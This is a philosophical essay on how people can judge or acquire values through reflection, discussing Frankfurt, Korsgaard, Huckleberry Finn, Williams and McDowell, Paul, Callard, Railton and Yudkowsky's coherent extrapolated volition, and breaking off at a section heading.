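In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters lists decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction among the ideas Frankfurt used to try to stop the regress, and questions how far Frankfurt succeeded.

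In *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), Frankfurt compared committing oneself decisively to a desire with checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the total, then check the check, and so on indefinitely. But stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. In the same way, her commitment to a desire is decisive when she believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. She is then wholehearted, in that she has no doubt about which side she is on in the conflict between her desires.

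Frankfurt's comparison with a sum explains why stopping need not be arbitrary, but a sum has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident of it. He offers no equivalent for desires. The perfectly consistent believer in honour killing could commit himself without reservation and be right that more reflection would not change his mind.

Frankfurt next proposed, in *The Faintest Passion*, that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with his attitude towards it, meaning that he has no inclination to change that attitude. Because satisfaction is the absence of an inclination, it needs no further attitude to support it, and the regress does not start. But people can lack any inclination to change because they are exhausted or have never met anyone who lives differently. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that this analysis fails because it still relies on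 a person's attitudes towards his own desires, and he proposes an objective analysis instead.

By his 2004 Stanford lectures, Frankfurt required very little for identification. Frankfurt (2005) says in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* that people identify by default with most of what they find in their minds, and may do so in "weary resignation". Holton (2009), in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes on Frankfurt's earlier work, also takes identification to mean acceptance, and a person can accept a desire without endorsing it. Frankfurt also denies that it matters how a person came to have his character. Philosophers who put historical conditions on autonomy reject this view.

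Another regress in the lectures concerns importance. Something is important only if it makes an important difference, so a person has to know which differences are important before he can tell whether anything is. Frankfurt thinks this regress can end only in the factual question of what the person already cares about. A person cannot help caring about some things, such as his children. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love doesn't usually come from a judgment that the children are valuable.

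In this later view, the final authority is love, which nobody can adopt or give up just by choosing to. This ends the regress, and it fits the LessWrong commenter's remark that a person's existing values are all she has to go on. But it loses most of what made second-order volitions attractive as judges, because they seemed to put a person in charge of what moved him. A man may also be unable to help caring about his family's honour. Frankfurt concedes that the things people love may conflict, often with no way to settle the conflict.

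### Korsgaard's argument from identity to humanity

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, tried to show in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reflection leads everyone to the same value. In her test, which she calls reflective endorsement, a person who notices a desire steps back and asks whether to treat it as a reason to act. For Korsgaard, this means asking whether the person could endorse acting on the desire as a law for herself. The person answers by consulting her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as mother, teacher or citizen. A teacher who wants to give a good mark to a student she likes may find that she couldn't do so and still think of herself as a decent teacher.

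Most of these identities depend on where somebody was born and what happened to her, so the test seems to make upbringing the authority again. Korsgaard argues that it doesn't, roughly as follows.

1. A reflective being cannot act on a desire without taking it to be a reason.
2. She gets her reasons from her practical identities.
3. She can give up any particular identity, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reasons to do anything.
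4. She needs some identity or other because she is human, in the sense of being an animal that reflects and so needs reasons.
5. If she treats any of her identities as giving her reasons, she must therefore value her own humanity.
6. Valuing her own humanity commits her to valuing everyone else's.

If this worked, it would answer the question about authority. Anybody who valued anything would already be committed to one value that did not depend on her upbringing, and could use it to judge the rest. G. A. Cohen, replying in the same book, raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso endorses the code on reflection and would lose his sense of who he is if he broke it, so by Korsgaard's test it appears to bind him. Korsgaard accepted that his obligations were in a sense real, but said he had not finished reflecting. She argued that if he asked why his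 code mattered, he would be led to the value of his own humanity, then to that of his victims, and would have to give up his way of life.

Critics most often reject step 6. They argue that the Mafioso could value his own humanity without valuing his victims', just as he values his own family and not theirs. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. If a victim begs the Mafioso to stop, he cannot hear the words as mere noise, and in understanding them he recognises a reason to stop. But a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to let him. Similarly, the atheist could work out what a Calvinist would think of her weekend without gaining a reason to change it.

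Step 5 is doubtful too. The parents Frankfurt describes make their children valuable to themselves by loving them, but they need not place any special value on their own capacity to love. Similarly, someone could accept that her identities give her reasons only because she is a reflective animal, without valuing herself for being one. Without these two steps, the Mafioso can use reflective endorsement to check whether an action fits the person he takes himself to be, but he learned to be that person from other Mafiosi.

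### Huckleberry Finn

In Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a white boy from a slave-holding town in Missouri who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. When Jim thinks they are close to free territory, he talks about buying his wife's freedom, and about getting an abolitionist to steal their children if the owner will not sell them. Huck is horrified. He believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm, and perhaps the children's owner too. After thinking it over, he decides to turn Jim in and sets off in the canoe to do it. But when two armed men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck finds he cannot give Jim up and tells them the man is white.

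Afterwards he is sure he did wrong. He blames this on not having started right when he was little, and decides not to bother about right and wrong in future. It never occurs to him that what he learned about slavery might be mistaken.

Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Every argument Huck can think of is for turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. Bennett compared him with Heinrich Himmler, who on Bennett's reading felt some sympathy for the people he was having murdered and overrode it on principle. Bennett concluded that people should check their principles against their sympathies. He did not think they should always follow their sympathies, because good principles can keep someone decent when they feel angry or mean.

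In Frankfurt's terms, Huck resembles the unwilling addict. He wants his desire to turn Jim in to be the one that moves him, but a different desire moves him instead. So his kindness seems to be a force other than his own. Frankfurt goes further in his later lectures, where a desire that a person rejects has no place in his priorities and doesn't give him even a weak reason to act. That seems right about Frankfurt's example of a father's inexplicable impulse to shoot his son, but it implies that Huck should ignore the one thing in his mind that counted against slavery.

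The looser idea of acceptance helps a little. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up and says "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He has arguably accepted his sympathy by then, though he still thinks it will damn him. But a thief tired of resisting the urge to steal could accept that urge in the same way.

Watson's account has a similar problem. If asked in a cool moment what a decent life requires, Huck would probably say respecting other people's property, including slaves. This reverses Watson's divorce example, because Huck's culture supports his judgement, and the desire that lacks a justification is his desire to protect Jim.

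Nomy Arpaly disputes the assumption that Huck has only a feeling on Jim's side. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that as Jim talks about his hopes and fears on the raft, Huck comes to see him as a person much like himself, although Huck never puts this into words. When he cannot give Jim up, he is responding to the facts that make it wrong to do so, without recognising them as reasons. Arpaly thinks he deserves moral credit for this, which he would not if he were simply squeamish about handing people over. If she is right, Huck is more sensitive to reasons when he acts than when he deliberates.

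Huck's case is strong evidence against the idea that a person's reflective part is less shaped by culture than the rest. Huck took his considered judgement from his town, along with the ideas of property and sin that he reflects with, and more reflection of the same kind would probably have made him surer of it. His sympathy for Jim comes more from what he has seen for himself. But this doesn't make unexamined feelings more reliable in general. Peter Singer suspected that people's unexamined response to the footbridge case was left over from the distant past, and a boy who felt the same stubborn fondness for a violent father could do harm by acting on it.

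Modern readers think Huck's sympathy was right because of their own considered judgement that slavery is wrong. A slaveholder could have read the same chapter as the story of a boy too soft to do his duty. Bennett was open about relying on his own morality, and said he could not prove it was better than the ones he called bad.

Readers who say that the sympathy was the real Huck, and that his principles were only what the town had taught him, may mostly be expressing their approval of the sympathy. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, when somebody rejects one of her own desires, people tend to count it as part of her true self if it is a desire to do something good, and to exclude it if it is a desire to do something bad. This is evidence against relying on such judgements.

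Huck might still have corrected his view by reflecting, if he had treated his reluctance as a judgement that it would be wrong to hand Jim over. He could then have looked for principles that fit this judgement. Rawls's filter would probably have excluded it, because Huck was upset and unsure of himself when he made it. Without the filter, it would have counted against the principle that people may own slaves, though many of his other convictions supported that principle.

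### Whether attitudes about reflection should come first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the same problem in the view that what someone should value depends on what an improved version of her would value. A person could be improved in many ways, and one suggestion is to choose among them by how she would like to be improved. Suppose she wants a colleague to suffer, but also wants to be rid of that desire. Her improved self would then no longer want the colleague to suffer. Carlsmith asks why the second desire should override the first, when both are just desires.

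One answer is that the wish to be rid of the spite should do the judging, because it is about the spite, whereas the spite is only about the colleague. But Huck could equally have wished to be rid of his softness towards Jim. Attitudes about the world can also count against attitudes about how to reflect. If a love of simple theories leads someone to conclusions they find monstrous, their reaction is a reason to trust that love less.

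The example is also persuasive partly because spite is bad. Suppose instead that she feels sorry for the colleague and wishes she were more hard-hearted. Few people would assume that this change would improve her, although her desires are related in the same way as before. This supports Watson's view that the authority comes from a judgement about what is worth wanting, and that a higher-order desire has it only when it rests on a good judgement.

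Carlsmith raises the same doubt about consistency, which many accounts of improvement treat as a requirement that can eliminate other values. He asks why a person should not treat it as one value among many and weigh it against what she would have to give up for it. He suspects that there is more to say for giving consistency a special place, and allows that the whole objection may be minor. One reason to do so is practical, since a woman who is sure both that she must keep a promise and that she must break it cannot do both. But this shows only that one conviction has to give way on that occasion. She may also both care about everyone equally and care most about her own children, and it is less obvious that she should give up either to make her values consistent.

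## Coming to hold a value one does not yet have

Luca gave up the honour rule because he already cared about fairness and evidence. If Huck had reasoned his way to protecting Jim, he would have had to start from a reluctance he already felt. Yet most adults value things that meant nothing to them as children, and many think they were right to start. If a person can judge only by her current values, it is hard to see how she could have had a reason to acquire a value she lacked.

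### Williams on reasons and motives

The English philosopher Bernard Williams set the terms of this debate in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), which distinguishes two things people can mean when they say that somebody has a reason to act. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the person has some motive that the act would serve. On the external interpretation, it can be true even if the person has no such motive. Williams thought that only internal claims are ever true.

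Williams called all of a person's motives together her subjective motivational set, or S. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, and none of these has to be selfish. S therefore contains her values, along with cravings she may not value at all. In later work, Williams wrote that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from her S to doing it.

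Williams's best-known example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain his action, and he acts rationally given that belief. But Williams thinks the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does. A desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, as the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle does. A desire also gives no reason for an act that would not satisfy it, and drinking petrol would not satisfy the man's desire for gin.

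The petrol drinker needs to correct a belief, and afterwards he will like gin as much as he did before. Williams also allows kinds of deliberation that do more than find means to ends. A person can work out how to satisfy several desires by putting them in order, or decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her. She can make a vague aim more specific, for example by deciding what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagining an outcome in more detail may also make her lose her desire for it or give her a new desire.

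Suppose Ines has just retired after thirty years of driving a bus. She wants to be useful to somebody, and has never thought about adult literacy. While working out what being useful would mean, she remembers a passenger who asked her every morning whether this was the number 12, though the number was on the front of the bus. She realises that he couldn't read it, and decides to offer to teach him.

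So far Ines has only specified an aim she already had. Then she imagines his mornings, with the same question and small embarrassment, and starts to want him not to have to ask. If his daughter taught him first, Ines would be delighted, even though she would have nothing left to do. So the new desire doesn't serve her wish to be useful. She now cares about something for its own sake that she had no attitude towards a week ago.

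Even if Ines always cared about other people's dignity, as a defender of fixed values could say, that concern could equally have led her to leave the man alone. It is harder to say whether her imagination gave her a reason or merely caused a change, as a drug might. Williams wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thought a good theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness.

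This supports most of the LessWrong commenter's claim, because deliberation must always start from the person's current S. But the elements of S govern the reasoning, as Cadilha explains in a discussion of Williams and McDowell, and the conclusion does not have to satisfy them. Each piece of deliberation can also change S, so the next may start from a different S. After enough steps, a person may hold values she would have found repellent at the beginning, though she approved of every step when she took it. Williams requires sound deliberation from her original S to these values, but he does not require that they appeal to her at the start.

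### McDowell on upbringing and conversion

In arguing against external reasons, Williams uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however carefully he thought about it. His family would still say that he has a reason to enlist. Williams argues against them roughly as follows.

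1. A reason for Owen to enlist must be something he could act on.
2. He could act on his family's reason only if he came to believe that it was one, and this would give him a new motive.
3. He would have to come to believe it by considering the matter correctly. If his family's speeches merely carried him away, that would not show that he had the reason beforehand.
4. Considering the matter correctly means deliberating correctly.
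5. Deliberation has to start from motives that he already has.
6. So if his motives lead to enlisting, the reason was internal all along, and if they do not, he cannot reach it by deliberating.

Williams concluded that external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He thought people could still call someone who ignores the suffering of others cruel or selfish. But Williams thought they were bluffing if they also called that person irrational while admitting that nothing in his S would move him.

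In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), John McDowell rejects step 4. He agrees that no argument could bring people to a new motive regardless of what they cared about before, but he denies that they have to acquire it by argument. A small child learns not to laugh at a crying friend because adults stop her, show her the friend's face, and praise her when she notices for herself, not because she deduces it from her earlier desires. Eventually she can see that a situation calls for kindness. In an earlier essay, *Virtue and Reason*, he compared this sensitivity to a perceptual capacity and added that a kind person can exercise it without having the concept of kindness. This fits Arpaly's view of Huck, who responded to what was in front of him without being able to say what it was.

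An adult who missed this upbringing may need something like a conversion. McDowell uses the word for an understandable change in what moves a person that does not come from reasoning controlled by his existing motives. In *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, Faulkner gives the example of one person who sees a situation as one in which friendship demands that he help, and another who sees it only as an opportunity. If the first person is right and the second comes to see the situation the same way, McDowell asks why we should not say that the second has become aware of reasons "that he had all along".

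In *Normativity in Internal Reason and External Reason Debate*, Moezzi objects that a conversion only supplies a new motive, and so a new internal reason. That is true of the man after his conversion, but it does not answer McDowell's claim that he already had the reason before converting, when he had no such motive.

If McDowell is right, enculturation can create biases that reflection has to correct, but it can also enable people to see reasons, much as growing up among Portuguese speakers enables a child to understand them. Someone who had never been brought up to value anything would not be a more impartial judge, because she would notice very little worth judging. It also follows that an upbringing can hide reasons. The people of Huck's town had reason to help Jim, but nearly everything they had learned since childhood stopped them from seeing it.

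This view is attractive when the new value is kindness, but a young man who joins a violent sect might give the same account of himself. He did not reason his way in from what he used to care about, the change makes sense to anyone who knows his history, and he says he can finally see what he was blind to. Intense experiences do not reliably improve people. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which may leave some people kinder and more generous and others harsher and more callous. McDowell can exclude the young man because he requires a convert to end up seeing matters correctly, but somebody has to decide whether the young man does. The young man would judge by the values the sect gave him, and his parents would judge by the ones their own upbringing gave them.

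McDowell accepts that there is no position outside all upbringings from which to check one's values. He still thinks people can revise what their upbringing taught them through reflection, as sailors repair Neurath's ship while at sea. *Unbounded Naturalism*, an essay on his book *Mind and World*, connects his account of upbringing with a "standing obligation" to reflect on what it has taught one. The sect member could sincerely meet that obligation and remain in the sect.

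Williams replied in 1995 that he had never meant deliberation to be as narrow as McDowell supposed. Because deliberation includes imagination, many apparent conversions are deliberation from the person's existing motivational set, S. He also argued that a claim about somebody's reasons ought to be distinctively about that person. On McDowell's account, he thought, "Owen has a reason to do this" means little more than that anyone who deliberated correctly would be motivated to do it. But a person's faults affect what he should do. Someone who knows he cannot control his drinking has good reason to stay out of a bar that a temperate man could safely enter.

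Williams seems right that advice has to fit the person who receives it, but this does not show that there was nothing for the cruel man to see. He and McDowell disagree partly about whether to call what the cruel man missed a reason of his. A person who has not yet converted cannot approve of the conversion by the value it will give her, because she does not have that value yet. McDowell concedes this, so his view is closer to Williams's than it looks, but he thinks she can have reasons that she cannot yet see.

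### Paul on choices that change the chooser

People sometimes choose whether to go through a change of this kind, and they have to choose beforehand. L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, asks whether they can do so rationally. In her 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire, a modern one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but you would also be an undead monster. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing that ever happened to them. But this may not help you much, because they are judging life as a vampire by what vampires like.

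Her more ordinary example is having a child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches the person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's case of Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learns what red looks like only when she leaves. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but seldom personally transformative. Paul thinks having a first child is both for most people.

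This makes trouble for expected utility theory, which tells a person to pick the act with the highest expected value:

$$EV(\text{act}) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{act}) \times V(\text{outcome}_i)$$

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She lists the possible outcomes of each choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. She values her present life at 50, and thinks there is a 70% chance that she would find having a child wonderful and a 30% chance that she would find it miserable. If "wonderful" is worth 60 and "miserable" 20, having a child comes to 48, and she should stay as she is. If "wonderful" is worth 80, it comes to 62, and she should have the child. So she needs to know how good the wonderful outcome would be, but according to Paul she cannot know this before she has a child. She cannot work it out from the label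 "wonderful", just as someone who has never tasted Vegemite cannot work out how delicious it is from being told that it is delicious.

She also cannot rely on rules for choosing under ignorance. One such rule, maximin, tells her to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require probabilities but still requires the values of the outcomes. She could instead ignore her own expectations and rely on surveys of other people. Paul describes the evidence as mixed and controversial, though on many measures parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average. Paul finds it bizarre that a woman who has always longed for children would then have to remain childless because of an average, or that, if the figures came out the other way, a woman who dreaded having children would have to become a mother.

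In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply that people can often estimate the value of an experience they have never had. A new experience may partly resemble familiar ones, and even incomplete knowledge of what it is like can be enough to assign probabilities to how desirable it will be. This seems right in many cases. A woman who has nursed a parent and raised a puppy knows something about broken nights and being needed, even if Paul is right that she does not know what it is like to hold her own newborn. Paul's claim that a prospective parent cannot determine the value "with any degree of accuracy at all" therefore looks too strong. Her argument also applies only to people who choose based on what having a child would be like for them, not to someone who chooses because they think bringing up a person is worth doing however it feels.

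But better estimates would not settle whether she should choose by her present values or by the ones she would have as a mother, even if she knew for certain that she would stop caring about the career she now loves and would not miss it. Richard Pettigrew has proposed a rule that gives some weight to both.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul proposes that people can choose for the sake of what she calls revelation. A woman deciding whether to have a child would ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she will become, rather than whether her life would be better. She can rationally choose to have a child if she values that discovery for its own sake, even without knowing how it will turn out, and she can rationally decline if she prefers to keep the life and preferences she knows.

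This account requires conceding more to the commenter than any other considered here, because the new values play no part in the choice. The woman uses a value she already holds, the value of discovery, and if she doesn't hold it, revelation gives her no reason to go ahead. Curiosity alone also can't settle which life she should try, since she would discover a great deal about herself by becoming a nun, too, or by joining the young man's sect. And it seems a weak reason for having a child, who may hope that her parents wanted more than to find out what parenthood was like.

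### Callard on aspiration

People seldom acquire values as abruptly as in Paul's examples, which put all the difficulty into a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love changes people little by little. Neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them transforms anyone. Agnes Callard argues that becoming a parent is often gradual too. Long before the decision, a woman may have spent time with other people's children and tried to become someone who could love a child of her own.

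Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music for its own sake. For now it mostly bores her, and she may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. She can't properly explain what is good about the music because she doesn't yet appreciate it, which is why she needs the class.

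Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, which anticipates a value she does not fully have. The reason reflects both the person she is now, who responds to treats, grades and her teacher's approval, and the person she is trying to become. Callard contrasts her with a merely ambitious person, such as a man who studies opera to impress his clients. He already grasps the value of the success he is pursuing.

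It is not obvious that the student's current values guide her, though they are the simplest explanation. She could satisfy the ones that favour taking the class without ever coming to love music. She likes treats, but she could buy them and stay at home. She admires people who know about music, but if she only wanted people to think her cultured, she could learn what to say in the interval. Yet she would consider the class a failure if she got top marks and the music still bored her.

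She might have a more general current value, such as wanting to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating. This would explain why the good marks do not satisfy her, but not why she spends her evenings on Brahms rather than on wine or the history of bridges, or how she knows what to listen for.

Another possibility is that her future love of music guides her. Callard similarly argues that the self a person aspires to become sets the standard for her present efforts, so the student looks up to her future self and tries to live up to it. This convincingly describes what trying to improve feels like. But a future love of music cannot cause her to buy a ticket tonight, and it may never exist. If she falls ill, leaves the class after a month and never comes to love music, it would be odd to say that she therefore had no reason to go to her lessons.

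The remaining answer is that her reason comes from something she already has. Callard describes it as an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Perhaps a passage in a slow movement once held the student's attention, and she suspects there is more to hear. She trusts a friend whose face changes when he listens. When she gets bored, she takes this as a sign that she is missing something, and listens again. This answer explains her behaviour better than the other two do, including how she can find her own attention inadequate by a standard she could not state. It would also explain why she had a reason to attend even if she never finishes the class.

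Williams could fit much of this into his account, since an S may include emotional reactions and dispositions of evaluation, and the student's response to that one passage is both. Her later love of music would then have grown out of something in her S by a long and imaginative route. Callard also concedes that the student has only her present resources to work with. But Callard adds that those resources can include a partial appreciation of something and the sense that it is partial, and that a person can act on this sense without first turning it into a value she fully holds.

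However, saying that the student has grasped part of a real good assumes that the good exists. A Mafioso's nephew, for example, might be a little squeamish but want to become a man of honour like his uncles. He can't yet say what is so fine about their way of life, but he has felt it once or twice, at a funeral and when a shopkeeper lowered his eyes. He takes his squeamishness as a sign that he is missing something, as the student does with her boredom, and practises until it goes away. In ten years he will say that he was right to persevere, and the student will probably say the same. Both have gone through the same process as they experience it, so anyone who thinks that only one of them learned something is relying on a view about the value of music and the wrongness of murder that neither of them got from aspiring.

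## What a person would value after ideal reflection

The music student and the Mafioso's nephew cannot properly judge their new values before acquiring them, and afterwards they judge them by those same values. Many philosophers therefore hold that what someone should value depends on her idealized values, the ones she would have if, for example, she knew all the relevant facts or had reflected for a very long time.

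People already reason a little like this. A man who wants to break with his brother may ask himself what he would think if he were less angry. He treats his present attitude as possibly mistaken, but he checks it against what he himself would think. So the proposal seems to allow for mistakes about values without requiring moral facts independent of people's attitudes.

### What the definition requires

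In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism. It holds that a thing is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if she would have certain attitudes towards it after a particular idealization procedure, and that it is valuable because she would have them. The attitudes are desires, judgements or commitments, depending on the version. "Relative to a person" means that the thing gives her reasons to act, though it may not give anyone else any.

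A moral realist could accept the definition if it left out the word "because". Suppose that kindness is valuable whatever anyone thinks of it, and that everyone who learned all the facts would notice this. Their idealized attitudes would then favour kindness, but would only detect its value, as a thermometer detects heat, whereas an idealizing subjectivist thinks the attitudes produce the value. Carlsmith also describes a less comfortable kind of realism, on which idealized attitudes do not always match the true values, so a perfectly informed and patient person could still value the wrong things.

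*Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post about the philosopher Peter Railton, turns this into a version of the question Socrates asked Euthyphro about the gods and piety. Even if my idealized self would choose whatever is best for me, is it best because he would choose it, or would he choose it because it is best?

### Railton's idealized adviser

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the best-known account of such a self. Railton starts with an ordinary person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. A then becomes A+, who also makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to be in A's position.

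Lonnie, for example, is travelling abroad, feels wretched, and craves a tall glass of milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids, although he knows how unappealing Lonnie would find them.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two have different needs. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't need more, but he might want A to seek some. Murphy (1999) notes that this appeal to second-order desires distinguishes Railton's account from those of Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt, who also defined a person's good by what that person would desire with better information. On Brandt's version, as Loeb (1995) describes it, a desire is rational if it would survive the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic.

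Railton does not accept the "because" in the definition, or at least not in a simple form. In his view, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluids good for him, and also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. He compares this to radioactive decay. If a uranium sample has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, a perfectly informed physicist will put the probability at one in five, but her estimate doesn't make it so. Still, the relevant facts about Lonnie are the ones Lonnie-Plus would rely on in forming his wish, so Lonnie-Plus's reactions help to select which facts matter. It is therefore less clear than in the uranium case that his reactions only record what is already true.

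Railton also partly answers the question of what could correct values the way observations correct beliefs. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he buys a few bottles of 7-Up because it is familiar, and wakes up the next day feeling much better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, without ever learning why they help. Experience has brought his wants closer to his interests. Railton warns that this process is unreliable, and that people can go their whole lives without noticing some of their most basic interests. Culture can help by passing on what earlier generations learned, but it can also teach people to want things that are bad for them.

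This kind of feedback works much better for thirst than for fairness. The relatives who killed Luca's great-aunt may have felt no worse afterwards, or even better. Railton is describing what is good for a person, which he distinguishes from what is morally good, and he accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need repulsive things to flourish. A fully informed Mafioso might well want his ordinary self to keep enjoying being feared.

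### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the same idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should be built to act on what people would want after various improvements. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Three of the eight clauses in Yudkowsky's formula refer back to people's wishes about themselves or about the procedure.

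| Clause | What it adds | Refers back to such wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B | No |
| Thought faster | Fred spends another week on a plan, or thinks with a better brain, and finds an easier way | No |
| Were more the people we wished we were | The procedure weakens traits that Fred would like to lose | Yes |
| Had grown up farther together | People develop by dealing with one another, and not each in a padded cell | No |
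| Converges rather than diverges | If the result depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the AI leaves their options open | No |
| Cohere rather than interfere | A strong, settled wish of a few people can outweigh a weak, confused wish of many | No |
| Extrapolated as we wish | The procedure leaves out desires that Fred would not want it to count | Yes |
| Interpreted as we wish | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Yes |

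To illustrate the third clause, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but he has invented this justification and in fact hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. This conclusion puts Fred's wish about his own character above his wish to kill Steve, and Watson questioned that kind of priority. The clause would seem to give the same priority to the Mafioso's nephew's wish to be rid of his squeamishness.

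Yudkowsky knew that such a procedure could end far from where it began, and he named several ways its results could be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with after an explanation to results they would find incomprehensible.

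Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should need much less confidence to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He thought people should be even more cautious when acting on a friend's behalf, and should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept.

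### Whether one adviser could know every life

An adviser who recommends one life over another has to know what each would be like. Rosati (1995) groups Railton's account with those of Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt as "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and explains that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. The prospective mother in L. A. Paul's example could not tell beforehand what having a child would be like for her, but a version of her who fully knew life both with and without a child apparently could.

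David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that there may be no such fully informed version of a person. Descriptions of the possible lives would not tell this adviser enough, as in Paul's cases. If she instead lives through them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what other lives are available. An adviser who has already worked as a stockbroker cannot find out what that ignorance is like.

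She could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end. But then she would have to compare the lives from a single point of view, and remembering contented ignorance may feel very different from living in it. Rosati makes a similar objection about personality. How a life seems to someone depends on her temperament as well as on what happens to her. A solitary woman and a sociable one would experience years in a lighthouse quite differently, and the adviser cannot be both when she gives her verdict. If she is sociable by then, she may remember being happy there and find the memory depressing.

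Railton anticipated some of this. He conceded that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when considering A's position, and compared the problem to an instrument that disturbs what it measures. He also suggested that a person could reach full information through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on the person's desires. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the outcome, which he called "a big 'if'". Sobel's example suggests that the order matters when the information includes experiences.

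A defender could settle for a less knowledgeable adviser. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived every possible life to recommend water over milk, and Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa are probably right that people can judge many experiences from partial resemblances to other experiences. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also limits the adviser's wishes for me to those based on information it could reliably convey to me, because it would be unreasonable for it to want me to want something I could not rationally come to want. This limit makes the adviser less alien, but also less useful to someone like the music student, who lacks an appreciation that nobody can give her in words.

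### Why idealize at all

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch is more likely to be right about the time, so we have good reason to prefer that person's judgement. But an idealizing subjectivist cannot say that informed, calm people are better at detecting what is valuable, because she thinks nothing is valuable until somebody has the relevant attitudes. Enoch asks why a person's actual attitudes are not good enough if attitudes create value. Critics suspect that subjectivists idealize mainly to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that milk is good for Lonnie.

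Sobel replied in 2009 that information ensures that a person's desire is really for the thing in question. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a simple robot with no feelings. Alfred cares about a happy puppy, and there isn't one. Learning the truth shows him what his desire was about without adding an outside standard. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again asking why subjectivists privilege some of our responses over others. Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

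Sobel's reply seems right about Alfred, but idealization usually involves much more than removing false beliefs about the thing desired. Suppose that Francene, another of Carlsmith's characters, prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She keeps paying to exchange her ticket for one she prefers, and could continue until she ran out of money. Once she notices this, she has a practical reason to change one of her preferences. But reversing any of the three would break the circle, and she may already know everything there is to know about the cities.

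### Who chooses the procedure

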